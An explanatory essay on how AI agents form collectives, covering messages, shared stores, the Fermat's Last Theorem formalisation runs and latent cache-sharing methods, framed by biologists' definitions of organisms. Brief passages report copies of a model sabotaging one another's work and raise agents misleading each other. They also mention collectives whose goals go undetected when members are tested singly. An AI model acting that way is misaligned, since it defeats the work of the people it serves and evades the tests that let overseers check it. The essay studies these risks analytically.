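# How communication bandwidth and shared state bind AI agents into collectives

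## AI collectives, organismality and what a language model can pass on

An AI agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions, context and tools and can act over many steps. Several agents whose actions depend on one another form an AI collective. Developers already run fairly large ones. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for instance, researchers had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and gave them a shared forum for coordinating.

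Suppose three agents have to repair a program that stores family records and answers questions about them. A user has entered "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", but the program fails to work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother. One agent has read the code that takes in the records, another has read the code that searches them, and a third has run the tests. Each has found something the other two need. They could send one another written messages, or they could put their findings in a shared store, which is a database that all three can read and write. Or the software that runs them could copy part of one model's internal state, the numbers it computed while reading the code, directly into another model. Researchers call this latent communication.

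All of these channels create coupling, which here means the degree to which one agent's state changes what another does next. Does closer coupling make the three agents more like a single organism? And can the program's owners still follow what passed between the agents and why the code changed?

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities distinct from those of any member. Testing the members one at a time might then reveal nothing wrong. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the collective intelligence of AI systems may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interaction, given enough computing power to run them. This gives developers some incentive to couple agents closely.

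### What a language model builds up as it reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the first family record, "Alice has daughter Beth", has four. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. A token's vector at a particular layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In early layers, the hidden state for "Beth" reflects little more than the word itself, but in later layers it can also reflect that this Beth is somebody's daughter.

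That extra information has to come from the other tokens, and self-attention is the only step in a layer at which tokens affect one another (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*). The model computes three more vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key represents what kind of information the token offers, and the value is the content. When the model gets to "Beth", it compares the query for "Beth" with the keys of all four tokens, which gives four scores. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, uses those weights to average the four values, and uses the average to update the hidden state for "Beth". If the weights were, say, 0.6 for "Alice", 0.1 for "has", 0.2 for "daughter" and 0.1 for "Beth", the value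 for "Alice" would dominate the average.

Attention runs only backwards through the text, so the hidden states for "Alice" contain nothing about "Beth", which comes later. The model cannot represent the complete relationship until the fourth token.

A token's keys and values therefore also stay fixed once the model has read it, so the model can store them in the KV cache and reuse them. While the model reads a prompt, it fills the cache with keys and values for every token at every layer. When it starts to write, it adds the keys and values of each new token and compares the new query with all the keys so far. After our sentence, the cache holds four keys and four values per layer (more in real models, which run several attention operations side by side), and after one more word it holds five of each. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the work for each new token grows in proportion to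 the length of the text with the cache, but with the square of the length without it.

The KV cache serves as the model's working memory. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same whatever it reads, while the cache records what it has read so far in the current run. According to Anthropic, only three things differentiate one agent from another: its context, its scaffolding (the software around the model) and the underlying model. Copies are agents that run on the same weights but have different contexts. If two copies have the same scaffolding, they therefore differ only in context, and the cache holds that context in the form the model uses. If the software replaced one copy's entire cache with the other's, the difference between them would disappear, at least until they read or wrote something new.

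Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested how much of a model's understanding is held in these numbers, using family sentences like the ones above. Of the 11 open-weight models they studied, those above about ten billion parameters could infer relationships that the text left unstated. The researchers recorded a model's hidden states while it read "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and again while it read "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They then replaced the states at the first "Beth" with the corresponding states for "Eve" and asked questions. The model answered as if Alice were Eve's mother and Carol were Eve's daughter, which neither text had stated. In another experiment, they implanted what they call "false memories" by altering a small set of keys and values, which changed the model's answers in predictable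 ways.

So a piece of internal state from one reading can work as information in another. But the experimenters made these transplants within a single model, whose layers already use those numbers in the same way, and they knew exactly which piece to move. When one agent passes state to another, the two may not use the numbers in the same way, and the sender may not know which piece to pass.

Text can carry much less than a cache. At each step of writing a message, the model reduces its final hidden state to a choice of one token, and the message carries only those choices. But an agent that receives a cache doesn't necessarily learn far more than one that receives a note, because the capacity of a channel, the most it could carry, can be much larger than the used information, the part the receiver acts on. Laus and colleagues shrank the caches of two mid-sized models by a factor of about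 5.8 and lost almost no accuracy on standard tests, so most of the raw bulk made little difference even to the models that had produced it.

### When a group counts as an organism

Biologists have never settled on one definition of an organism. The philosopher Jonathan Birch remarks in *The ‘Cell State’ Revived?* that a physiologist, an immunologist and an evolutionary theorist would each define it differently. The definition that carries over most easily to groups comes from the evolutionary biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann. In *Beyond society* (2009), they note that every organism began as a group of simpler units, which now cooperate closely and have almost no conflicts, and they propose this near-unanimous cooperation as the defining trait. Organismality is then a matter of degree, and a group has more of it when its parts cooperate more and have fewer conflicts.

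Strassmann and Queller's earlier chapter, *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (2007), distinguishes complexity of purpose from complexity of cross-purpose. A watch has the first kind because its parts all serve one end. A flock of birds has the second, since much of its complexity comes from members competing for food and mates and hiding behind one another from predators.

Cooperation and conflict need separate scales because, as Strassmann explains in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), an announcement from Rice University, "the opposite of high cooperation is not conflict" but an absence of cooperation. In *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann label the four combinations of high and low cooperation and conflict as follows.

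| | More conflict | Less conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **More cooperation** | Societies: a human city | Organisms: a human body, an ant colony |
| **Less cooperation** | Competitors: a lion and a gazelle | Simple groups: a strawberry plant and its offshoots |

A city needs an enormous amount of cooperation to function, but its inhabitants have far too many conflicts for it to count as an organism. The cells of a human body also cooperate, but they have very few conflicts. A tumour grows when cells divide faster than their neighbours, but in *Tamed Conflict* (Lenzen, 2019), Strassmann says it is surprising from an evolutionary standpoint how seldom this happens. An ant colony can be classed with the body, with a reservation. In some social insects, disputes over matters such as who produces the males harm the colony so much that Queller and Strassmann would not call it an organism. Their safest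 example of a colony that qualifies is the honeybee's. Strawberry plants have little conflict but barely cooperate. A thousand copies of a language model that answer a thousand unrelated users would presumably belong in the same category as the strawberries, however similar the copies are.

*Beyond society* treats many traits commonly associated with organisms as inessential: physical contiguity, indivisibility, clonality or high relatedness, development from a single cell, joint transmission of genes over the short or long term, early separation of reproductive cells from the rest, and membership in the same species. Most of these traits have living counterexamples. The bees in a colony fly separately and differ genetically. A lichen combines a fungus with an alga or a bacterium, so its parts belong to different species and don't develop from a single cell. The bobtail squid acquires its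 luminous bacteria anew in each generation instead of inheriting them.

Without these traits, the remaining claim is about how parts behave towards one another, and one can ask whether it holds for software. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, Queller and Strassmann (2016) define the organism by observable functional characteristics, and they do not rule out in advance an organism whose parts are dispersed or interact only for a time. Agents on three separate servers are no more dispersed than bees in a field, so their separation alone does not exclude them. In their 2007 chapter, Queller and Strassmann name machines as the only things besides organisms that seem to show complexity of purpose.

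They were writing about life, however, and in the 2016 paper they add that the parts of an organism must have evolved to benefit one another. AI agents have no such evolutionary history. The nearest substitute is probably whether training and instructions have led each agent to pursue the success of the others or of the common task. The philosopher Ellen Clarke, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* discusses, identifies biological individuals by what certain mechanisms do, such as limiting competition among the parts, and allows that very different materials could do it. But Clarke too has natural selection in mind. If selection is essential to the concept, organismality in AI collectives is an analogy, but one that still lets us observe and compare how much agents help and obstruct one another.

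Strassmann and Queller, in *The social organism* (2010), added a condition: no grouping above the organism may be as unified as the organism itself. The parts of a liver cell cooperate closely, but the body it belongs to is also unified, so the body is the organism and the cell is a part. The condition selects the highest level at which near-complete cooperation holds. If the three agents mending the family records were as unified as a group as each is internally, the group would have a better claim to be the organism than its members. But if they belonged to an equally unified fleet of three hundred agents, the fleet would have the better claim.

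Organisms can form from like parts or from unlike ones. Queller and Strassmann call an organism of like parts fraternal, giving the cells of a body and the bees of a colony as examples. The parts can replace one another, and they gain at first from their numbers. Kinship limits conflict, since a worker bee that never breeds still passes on its genes through its relatives. An egalitarian organism joins unlike parts. The standard example is the complex cell with its mitochondria, which supply its energy and descend from free-living bacteria. The first gain comes from a division of labour. Neither partner can give up reproduction for the other's sake, and mutual dependence has to limit conflict instead of kinship.

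By this division, copies of one model look fraternal and a team of models from different developers looks egalitarian. But shared weights don't guarantee that copies will have shared interests, whereas cells and bees that share genes do have them, because selection rewards whatever spreads those genes. When Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible instructions for the same program, the copies sabotaged one another's work.

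### Coupling, cooperation and unity of interests

The copies in that experiment were coupled, since each kept changing what the others had to deal with, but they did not cooperate and their interests clashed. Many biological systems are also high on one of coupling, cooperation and unity of interests but low on another. The three are easy to confuse because all of them are high in a healthy body.

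The malaria parasite and its host affect each other in a great many ways, but most biologists would refuse to call them one organism because each has adaptations that thwart the other. As Queller and Strassmann put it, "Interaction alone is not enough." They also describe cooperation without unity of interests. Some ants raid the nests of another species, carry off the pupae and raise them as workers. The captives forage for and defend the colony that took them, and it runs harmoniously apart from an occasional rebellion. A bird that feeds a cuckoo chick works just as hard for a chick that isn't its own. Someone who counted only helpful acts would score both pairs as highly organismal. The counterpart in an AI collective is an agent that helps because another agent has misled it. The strawberry plants have unity of interests without interaction or cooperation, and so do copies of a model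 that have the same instructions and never communicate.

For the agents with the broken program, counting the numbers that pass between them would measure at most their coupling. Identical instructions would be evidence of common interests and a reason to expect cooperation, but an observer still has to watch the agents to find out whether they cooperate. Queller and Strassmann likewise use relatedness and interdependence to explain observed cooperation and conflict, not as a substitute for observing them.

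Close cooperation also makes it harder to divide credit. Birch (2012), in *Collective Action in the Fraternal Transitions*, describes this problem for insects that share a task, and the same arithmetic applies to the three agents. Suppose the repair is worth B and needs all three findings. An equal split credits each agent with B/3, even if one of them did nearly all the work. Another method credits each agent with what would have been lost without it. Since the repair fails if any finding is missing, each agent then gets the full B, and the credits add up to 3B, more than the repair is worth. Birch leaves open whether a subtler formula might do better. Until someone finds one, even a person who has read every message may be unable to say clearly which agent fixed the program.

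There is also disagreement about how much weight coupling should have. Queller and Strassmann acknowledge that most definitions of the organism refer to processes that interact and work together, but they emphasize working together. A biologist who emphasized interaction would expect a richer channel to do more to turn three agents into one. Birch's 2012 paper offers some support for that view. Birch suggests that the parts of a highly integrated group may have lost so much control over their own behaviour that it is doubtful whether they still count as separate parties that can cooperate or conflict. One could say the same of an agent whose working memory another agent has written. Birch's essay on the cell state contains a reply, which is that people also depend on their society to survive and take much of their behaviour from the signals others send them, yet they remain agents with interests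 of their own.

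## Text messages and shared stores

Suppose the fault in the family-records program is a mismatch between two pieces of code. The intake code saves the link from Alice to Beth under the label "daughter", while the code that looks for grandparents follows only links labelled "child". One agent has read the first piece and another has read the second, so neither can see the mismatch alone. The simplest way to find it is for the first agent to send the second a message.

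### How a message carries a finding

The receiver gets only the tokens the sender writes, not the probabilities the model computed for the alternatives. Suppose that after "The intake code", the model gives "always" a probability of 0.55 and "usually" a probability of 0.40. If the software picks "always", the receiver cannot tell that "usually" was almost as likely.

The message also omits whatever the sender did not write down. That loss can be much larger, because the sender has not read the search code and cannot tell which details matter there. It might report that the intake code works as intended without mentioning the label.

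Vocabulary size and message length limit how much information a message can carry. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a message of 100 tokens carries at most 1,700 bits, or about 210 bytes. Real messages carry less, because readers could predict much of any sentence from the rest of it.

The software then copies the tokens to the receiver without loss. In speech, errors can arise at both ends, according to *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980). Speakers distort the ideal message as they turn an intention into grammar, words and sounds, and listeners can make a new mistake at each step back from the sounds to the intention. In the paper's example, a listener struggles to distinguish "tell Bob rings" from "till Bob brings". Agents that exchange text don't mishear each other, but they can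 still choose the wrong words or misinterpret a well-worded message.

Finally, the receiver reads the words and builds its own cache. This cache differs from the sender's, even if the two agents are copies, because the receiver reads the message after a different context. The difference is partly an advantage, because the second agent reads about the label "daughter" with the search code already in its context and can spot a mismatch that the sender could not. Words also work between agents that run different models.

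Both agents use computation to exchange a message. The sender runs its model once for each token and must generate the tokens in order. The receiver can process the whole message at once, which is faster, but it repeats work the sender already did to represent the same content internally. The message then stays in the receiver's context, where it takes up space and slightly increases the computation needed for every later token.

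### Blackboards

The third agent, which ran the tests, might need the same finding. Instead of writing to each colleague, the first agent could post the finding in a shared store that both can read. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents whose shared store was a codebase. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler. Developers also combine stores with messages. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes teams of agents that have both a mailbox for writing to one another and a shared task list. A store could hold internal states instead of words, but the ones in this section hold text, code and database records.

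The idea is much older than language models. Hearsay-II, a program built at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It consisted of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that each had one speciality and communicated only through a database called the blackboard. Each had a condition that specified when it could contribute and an action that added to the blackboard or changed what was there.

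For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", one knowledge source divided the recording into short segments of sound and posted them on the board. The new segments triggered a second, which proposed syllables. The syllables triggered a third, which looked them up in a dictionary of 1,011 words and typically proposed about 50 candidate words for each position. Others joined words into phrases, predicted which words might come before or after, and rated each hypothesis for credibility. A change on the board was enough to trigger the next step, so the knowledge sources didn't have to call or refer to one another.

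That rule alone would have triggered far too many actions at once, so Erman and colleagues added a scheduler that estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one. With this arrangement, Hearsay-II interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly.

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the design with language models. For each question, their system generates a few experts in relevant fields and adds five standing roles: a planner, a critic, a decider, a cleaner that deletes useless messages, and a conflict-resolver. A control unit, also a language model, reads the board and selects the agents for the next round. Each selected agent takes the entire board as its prompt and posts its reply there. The agents have no private memory and communicate only through the board. The process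 stops when the decider gives an answer. If it hasn't given one after four rounds, all the agents propose answers and the system chooses the one most similar to the rest.

On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, this system averaged 81.7 percent. The best rival multi-agent system that Han and Zhang ran on all six averaged 80.6 percent, and a single Qwen model reasoning step by step averaged 80.1 percent, so the board added less than two points to what one agent could do. The choice of models evidently mattered more than the board. On MATH, a set of 500 competition problems, the single Qwen model scored 76.4 percent, while the board scored 72.8 percent with a random mixture of Qwen and Llama, a weaker model at mathematics. When Han and Zhang used Qwen for every agent, the board scored 78.6 percent. With Llama for every agent, it scored 58.4 percent, below the 62.2 percent that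 one Llama model scored alone.

On MATH, Han and Zhang's system used 4.7 million tokens. The agents wrote only about 1.0 million of these and read the other 3.7 million, because each message is written once but read by every agent that the control unit selects afterwards. When Han and Zhang removed the control unit and let the agents decide for themselves whether to respond, the total rose to 13.9 million tokens and accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on MATH fell by 1.6 points when the cleaner only marked redundant messages instead of deleting them.

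Han and Zhang also present their blackboard system as using fewer tokens than rivals that search for a good workflow before they start, such as AFlow. The blackboard system used 4.4 million tokens to answer the 500 questions, while AFlow used 16.7 million in total. About 14.6 million of AFlow's tokens were used for the search, which it has to do only once, and 2.1 million for answering the questions. At those rates, AFlow would use fewer tokens in total after roughly 3,000 questions, though it was also about three points less accurate.

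A blackboard is more useful when no single agent can read all the material. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) studied questions whose answers lay in a few of many files. They gave each helper agent a cluster of files to study in advance. A main agent then posted a request on the board, such as one for a table with certain columns, and each helper decided whether it had anything relevant. In one case, three of eight helpers responded and together supplied every file the question required.

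With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the blackboard averaged 28.5 percent success over three benchmarks, compared with 24.0 percent for a version in which the main agent assigned tasks to helpers by name. A single agent that received all the files in its prompt averaged 7.7 percent. In the largest collection, 1,556 files on astronomy, the blackboard succeeded on 18.0 percent of questions and assignment on 8.5 percent. An agent that assigns work has to know which helper holds which files, and this becomes harder as the number of files grows.

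Salemi and colleagues report relative gains of 13 to 57 percent over the best alternative across four models. The 57 percent gain came from the weakest model, whose score rose from 5.0 to 7.9 percent. The blackboard also cost about 1.8 times as much per question as assigning tasks, because every helper has to read a request before it can decline. Volunteering removes the need for a coordinator who knows each helper's expertise, but it requires more reading, as in Han and Zhang's experiment.

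### A thousand agents and one store

Stores become more attractive as a group grows. Linking every pair of *n* agents directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, while connecting them all to a shared store takes *n*. Three agents need three links either way, but 1,000 agents need 499,500 direct links or only 1,000 links to a store.

A sensible team would not use all of those pairs. If one leader exchanges messages with 999 helpers, the team needs only 999 links, about as few as with a shared store. But everything the helpers learn from one another then has to pass through the leader's context. A database can hold far more than any context and can answer many agents at once.

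The number of links is also a poor measure of how much the agents read. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents posts a 200-token note. The store then holds 200,000 tokens, and if every agent reads every note, the group reads 200 million. After ten such rounds, each agent would need room for two million tokens of notes, plus anything it read about its own task. If each agent instead retrieved the 20 notes most relevant to its work, it would read 4,000 tokens per round.

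A large store has to let agents find the right entries without reading the rest. Han and Zhang's agents could read the whole board because there were only a few of them and they stopped after four rounds. A larger team needs something more like an index or a task list that agents can filter.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's two formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem show what such a store can do. The theorem is that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Formalising it means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. The work divides into thousands of smaller theorems, but each depends on others, so an agent has to know which ones other agents have already proved.

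Agents running Anthropic's model Claude began well in their first attempts, but according to Anthropic they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose platform the team adopted next.

That platform, Prove2Me, keeps a shared graph of statements. An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can split it into smaller ones that together imply it, and the platform records the links. Other agents can then ask which unproved pieces are ready to work on, or search plain-language descriptions for a theorem they can reuse. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so agents rarely need to edit the same one. Once all the pieces of a statement are proved, the platform marks the statement as proved, which can in turn complete the proofs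 of statements above it in the graph.

A change in the graph could therefore redirect agents without anyone messaging them. On the fifth day of the successful run, three agents noticed within 25 seconds of one another that the platform had marked an important theorem by Barry Mazur as proved, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything above it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

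Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me with the success. The comparison is informative but imperfect, because the team also introduced a new harness, the software that runs the agents, and about 7 percent of the substantive code in the final proof came from the failed attempts.

In November 2026, a second team, with 1,000 agents, reproduced the result using general tools instead of the specialised platform (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Each agent worked on its own virtual machine and connected to a shared SQL database, which the agents used to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They also had a second shared store, a code repository where they submitted their proofs and a grader checked them.

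| | First run, August 2026 | Second run, reported November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Shared store | Prove2Me's graph of statements | SQL database and code repository |
| Starting material | One-line goal and existing Lean libraries | 60 statements to prove, definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 lemmas from the first run |
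| Direction | Occasional priorities from a researcher | One lead agent and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About one-third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About one-seventh as long |

The second run was about nine times as fast and used far fewer tokens, but the database cannot explain all of the improvement. The agents in the second run used a newer model. They also had 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and 47 proved lemmas, so earlier work had largely settled the hardest planning decisions, about which intermediate results to aim for. That earlier work alone could explain much of the reduction in tokens and proof length.

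Part of the speed came from having more agents. If "dozens" meant 50, the first run took up to 13,200 agent-hours and the second up to 28,700. Using separate machines made it possible to run that many agents. Martin reports that on a single shared machine, the team had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The team also divided the agents into a lead and helpers in advance, which may have saved the agents from settling who should do what.

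Isolating the effect of the store would require running the same model with the same lemmas, roles and machines, once with the database and once with only messages. Still, the second run shows that a team of this size can coordinate through a general-purpose database, without a platform built for mathematics. The agents could hardly have coordinated by each reading everything, because a third of six billion tokens is two billion, and an agent with room for a million tokens could have held one two-thousandth of that.

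All the agents in both runs had the same goal, and a proof by one helped the rest. The runs are therefore good evidence that a store can help agents that already have a reason to cooperate, but they don't show whether a store would give other agents a reason to.

### How a shared store fails

An entry in a shared store can go out of date. On the morning of the fifth day of the first run, the agents' shared plan still estimated that the remaining work on Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks. One agent reached a shorter estimate during the day, but the plan did not change until about 3:30 p.m., and the agents finished the work that evening. An agent that had chosen its next task using the old estimate might have avoided a part of the proof that was nearly done.

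An agent's copy of the store can also be out of date when the store itself is correct. Minutes after the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one agent was still relying on an earlier reading in which the last step was open. The agent noticed the discrepancy and queried the platform again. Agents can reduce this risk by checking an entry just before acting on it, though each check takes time and gives them more to read.

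Agents can also make conflicting writes to a shared store. Suppose two of the agents repairing the family records both see that nobody has claimed the job of changing "child" to "daughter", and each writes its name beside that job on the task list. If the store keeps only the later name, the first agent keeps working without knowing it has lost the claim. Databases prevent this with transactions, which combine the check and the claim into one indivisible step, so the second agent's claim fails and it can look for another job. One reason Martin gives for choosing SQL is that it handles simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents.

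Transactions cannot prevent conflicts of meaning. One agent might change the search code to follow "daughter" while another changes the intake code to save "child". Each edit is valid and touches a different file, but together they leave the program as broken as before. Hearsay-II handled disagreements by keeping rival hypotheses on the board, each with a credibility rating, until one fitted into a better overall interpretation. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*, an earlier paper on the system, explains that explicit links between hypotheses made this possible. In Han and Zhang's system, the conflict-resolver names the agents whose messages contradict each other. Those agents talk in a private part of the board, and then each posts a new message. Both methods work only if something in the system detects the contradiction.

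The most serious failure may be an error that every reader picks up. If the first agent sends a false message to one colleague, it misleads only that colleague, who may still hear otherwise from the third agent. If it wrongly posts on the shared board that the intake code is correct, both colleagues may stop checking that code, and each may take the other's silence as confirmation.

The agents in the first Fermat run guarded against this by checking one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. The checks sometimes missed errors. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma because it had argued a case that it should have computed. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof. That evening, about an hour and a half before the run ended, an agent withdrew its approval of part of another lemma after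 a different objection.

Lean gave them a second safeguard. It does not accept a proof of a false statement, so a bad entry could waste effort but could not become a false theorem. Because Prove2Me checked each proof separately, it could have missed errors in how the proofs fitted together, so Anthropic rechecked all 29,511 theorems behind the final result outside the platform. Few shared stores have a comparable safeguard, and there is no automatic checker for a note such as "this part will take weeks".

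Early mistakes can be especially harmful because later entries build on them. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARIADNE* that in blackboard systems for programming contests, a poor initial choice of strategy can dominate everything that follows. Their system keeps several drafts in a search tree and can return to an earlier one when tests reveal problems. On one regional contest, it solved 7 of 13 problems within five attempts, while the best competing system solved 5. But the system also generates its own tests and repairs its own code, so returning to earlier drafts may account for only part of the gain.

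Another precaution is to limit what each agent can read. Salemi and colleagues had their helpers post answers on a separate board that only the main agent could read. This kept the helpers from influencing one another, so one helper's error could not spread to the rest before they answered. But the helpers also could not correct one another, and a correction of that kind exposed the false lemma in the Fermat run.

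## Passing activations and caches directly

The agent that read the intake code might leave the label "daughter" out of its note. If the software gave the second agent the first one's internal state instead, the first agent wouldn't have to decide in advance what to mention. The second agent could pick out the label when it reached "child" in the search code. The agents would also save the time spent writing and reading a note.

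*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works on latent communication and sorts them by what the sender passes on, how the software aligns this with the receiver's layers and representations, and how the software fuses it into the receiver's computation.

### What to pass, how to align it and how to fuse it

The smallest payload is an embedding, the vector that represents a token before it enters the first layer. Chau Pham and colleagues used embeddings in CIPHER, an early method from 2023. Instead of picking one token, as Liu describes it, the sender passes on an average of the embeddings of every token in its vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities it has computed for them:

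*e* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>V</sub>e<sub>V</sub>*

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary. When "always" and "usually" are almost equally likely, the receiver gets a blend of the two, which preserves uncertainty that would be lost if the sender chose one word. The label "daughter" would still be missing if the sender had no reason to mention it.

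Hidden states carry more of the sender's processing. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which the sender composes a plan and the software records the last-layer hidden state just before each token. The software passes these vectors through a small trained adapter and puts them in the receiver's input in place of the plan's words. The receiver is also trained to use them. On the "seen" tasks of Alfworld, a simulation of household chores, the receiver succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.1 percent for a model trained on written plans. On competition mathematics, written plans did slightly better, at 38.4 percent compared with 36.9 percent. Shortening a message to eight vectors still gave competitive results and made communication up to 24 times faster.

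The largest payload is the sender's whole KV cache.

Activations and caches are easy to align between copies of the same model, because identical weights give the numbers the same meaning. Different models usually need a trained translator. The software must also match the sender's layers to the receiver's. Interlat feeds the output of the sender's last layer into the receiver's first, while most cache methods connect each layer to the corresponding one.

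To fuse the payload, the software can place it beside the receiver's own state, add it to that state, or overwrite part of the state with it. Liu treats the three questions as separable in concept, though not fully independent in practice.

Liu also distinguishes a message from a cache that developers reuse only to save computation. RelayCaching, for example, applies when one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's prompt. It reuses the cache the first agent built while writing, so the second agent doesn't have to recompute most of it. This speeds up the exchange but doesn't make the message richer, because the second agent would have read the same text anyway.

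### LatentMAS: thinking in hidden states

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent produces text. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver run in a chain, all on the same model.

The planner reads the question and its instructions, which gives a last-layer hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>* for the final token. An ordinary model would now choose a token and take that token's embedding as its next input. LatentMAS skips the choice and uses the hidden state itself. Since the first layer expects embeddings, and last-layer hidden states have different statistical patterns, LatentMAS first converts the state:

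*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *h<sub>t</sub>W<sub>a</sub>*, where *W<sub>a</sub>* ≈ *W*<sub>out</sub><sup>−1</sup>*W*<sub>in</sub>

*W*<sub>in</sub> is the table of embeddings that the model uses for its input, and *W*<sub>out</sub> is the table it uses to score possible next tokens. *W<sub>a</sub>* approximately undoes *W*<sub>out</sub> and then applies *W*<sub>in</sub>. Because *W*<sub>out</sub> is not square and has no true inverse, Zou and colleagues compute *W<sub>a</sub>* by regression, once for each model and without any training. The planner repeats the step *m* times to produce *m* "latent thoughts".

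By then, each layer of the planner's cache holds keys and values for the *t* tokens it read and the *m* thoughts that followed. The software places them in front of the critic's own, layer by layer:

*K*<sub>critic</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup> ← [*K*<sub>planner</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup> ; *K*<sub>critic</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup>] and *V*<sub>critic</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup> ← [*V*<sub>planner</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup> ; *V*<sub>critic</sub><sup>(*l*)</sup>], for every layer *l*

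The critic then produces its own latent thoughts, comparing its queries with both sets of keys, and passes the enlarged cache to the refiner. If the agents with the broken program worked this way, the second agent's query for "child" could match the first agent's key for "daughter", even if the first agent had never singled that word out.

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS achieved accuracy up to 14.6 percent higher than single models and text-based teams on nine benchmarks, used 70.8 to 83.7 percent fewer output tokens, and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast. The reductions in tokens and running time are more consistent than the gains in accuracy. With agents arranged in a chain, LatentMAS scored between 1.6 points below and 2.3 points above the same team using text, across three sizes of Qwen3 model and four tests of science, medicine and school mathematics. On the school mathematics problems,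 LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B scored 93.8 percent with 860 output tokens per problem, while the text version scored 92.3 percent with 2,324.

### How much a cache can carry

Qwen3-8B shows how much larger a cache is than a message. The model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) reports that its cache has 36 layers, each with eight keys and eight values per token, and that each key or value contains 128 numbers. At the usual 16 bits per number, the upper limits are as follows.

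| Payload | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One token of text | log<sub>2</sub> 152,000 | about 17 |
| One hidden state | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| One token's cache | 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 16 | 1,179,648 |

The cache for one token could therefore hold nearly 70,000 times as much information as the token itself. Zou and colleagues are more cautious about hidden states. They calculate that one latent thought in this model could hold as much information as 377 tokens, which amounts to about 1.6 bits per number instead of 16.

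Caches are bulky. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed caches of short questions between Qwen3 models and estimated the messages at 27 to 30 megabytes each. The text messages they used for comparison were 3 to 4 kilobytes.

But a copy could get the same information from far fewer bits. A model computes its cache from text by a fixed procedure, and no such computation can add information to what went in. If *X* is the text and *C* = *f*(*X*) is the cache, then

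*H*(*C*) ≤ *H*(*X*)

where *H* is the amount of information in bits. Suppose the intake code is 5,000 tokens long. It contains at most 86,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, and so does its cache, although the cache takes up 737 megabytes. A copy that received all the text the first agent had read and written could rebuild the cache exactly, apart from rounding.

This limit also applies to latent thoughts. LatentMAS makes no random choices while an agent thinks, so a copy with the same input could repeat the thoughts. Zou and colleagues call their transfer lossless and prove that receiving the cache has the same effect as receiving the earlier agents' outputs directly. The proof supports their claim, but it also implies that the cache adds nothing to those outputs.

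A cache contains more information than a short summary, so the receiver can select the details it needs. The receiver also avoids processing the 5,000 tokens again.

Whether that saves time depends on the connection. Liu gives the condition as

*t*<sub>saved</sub> > *t*<sub>setup</sub> + *S*/*B* + *t*<sub>align</sub> + *t*<sub>inject</sub>

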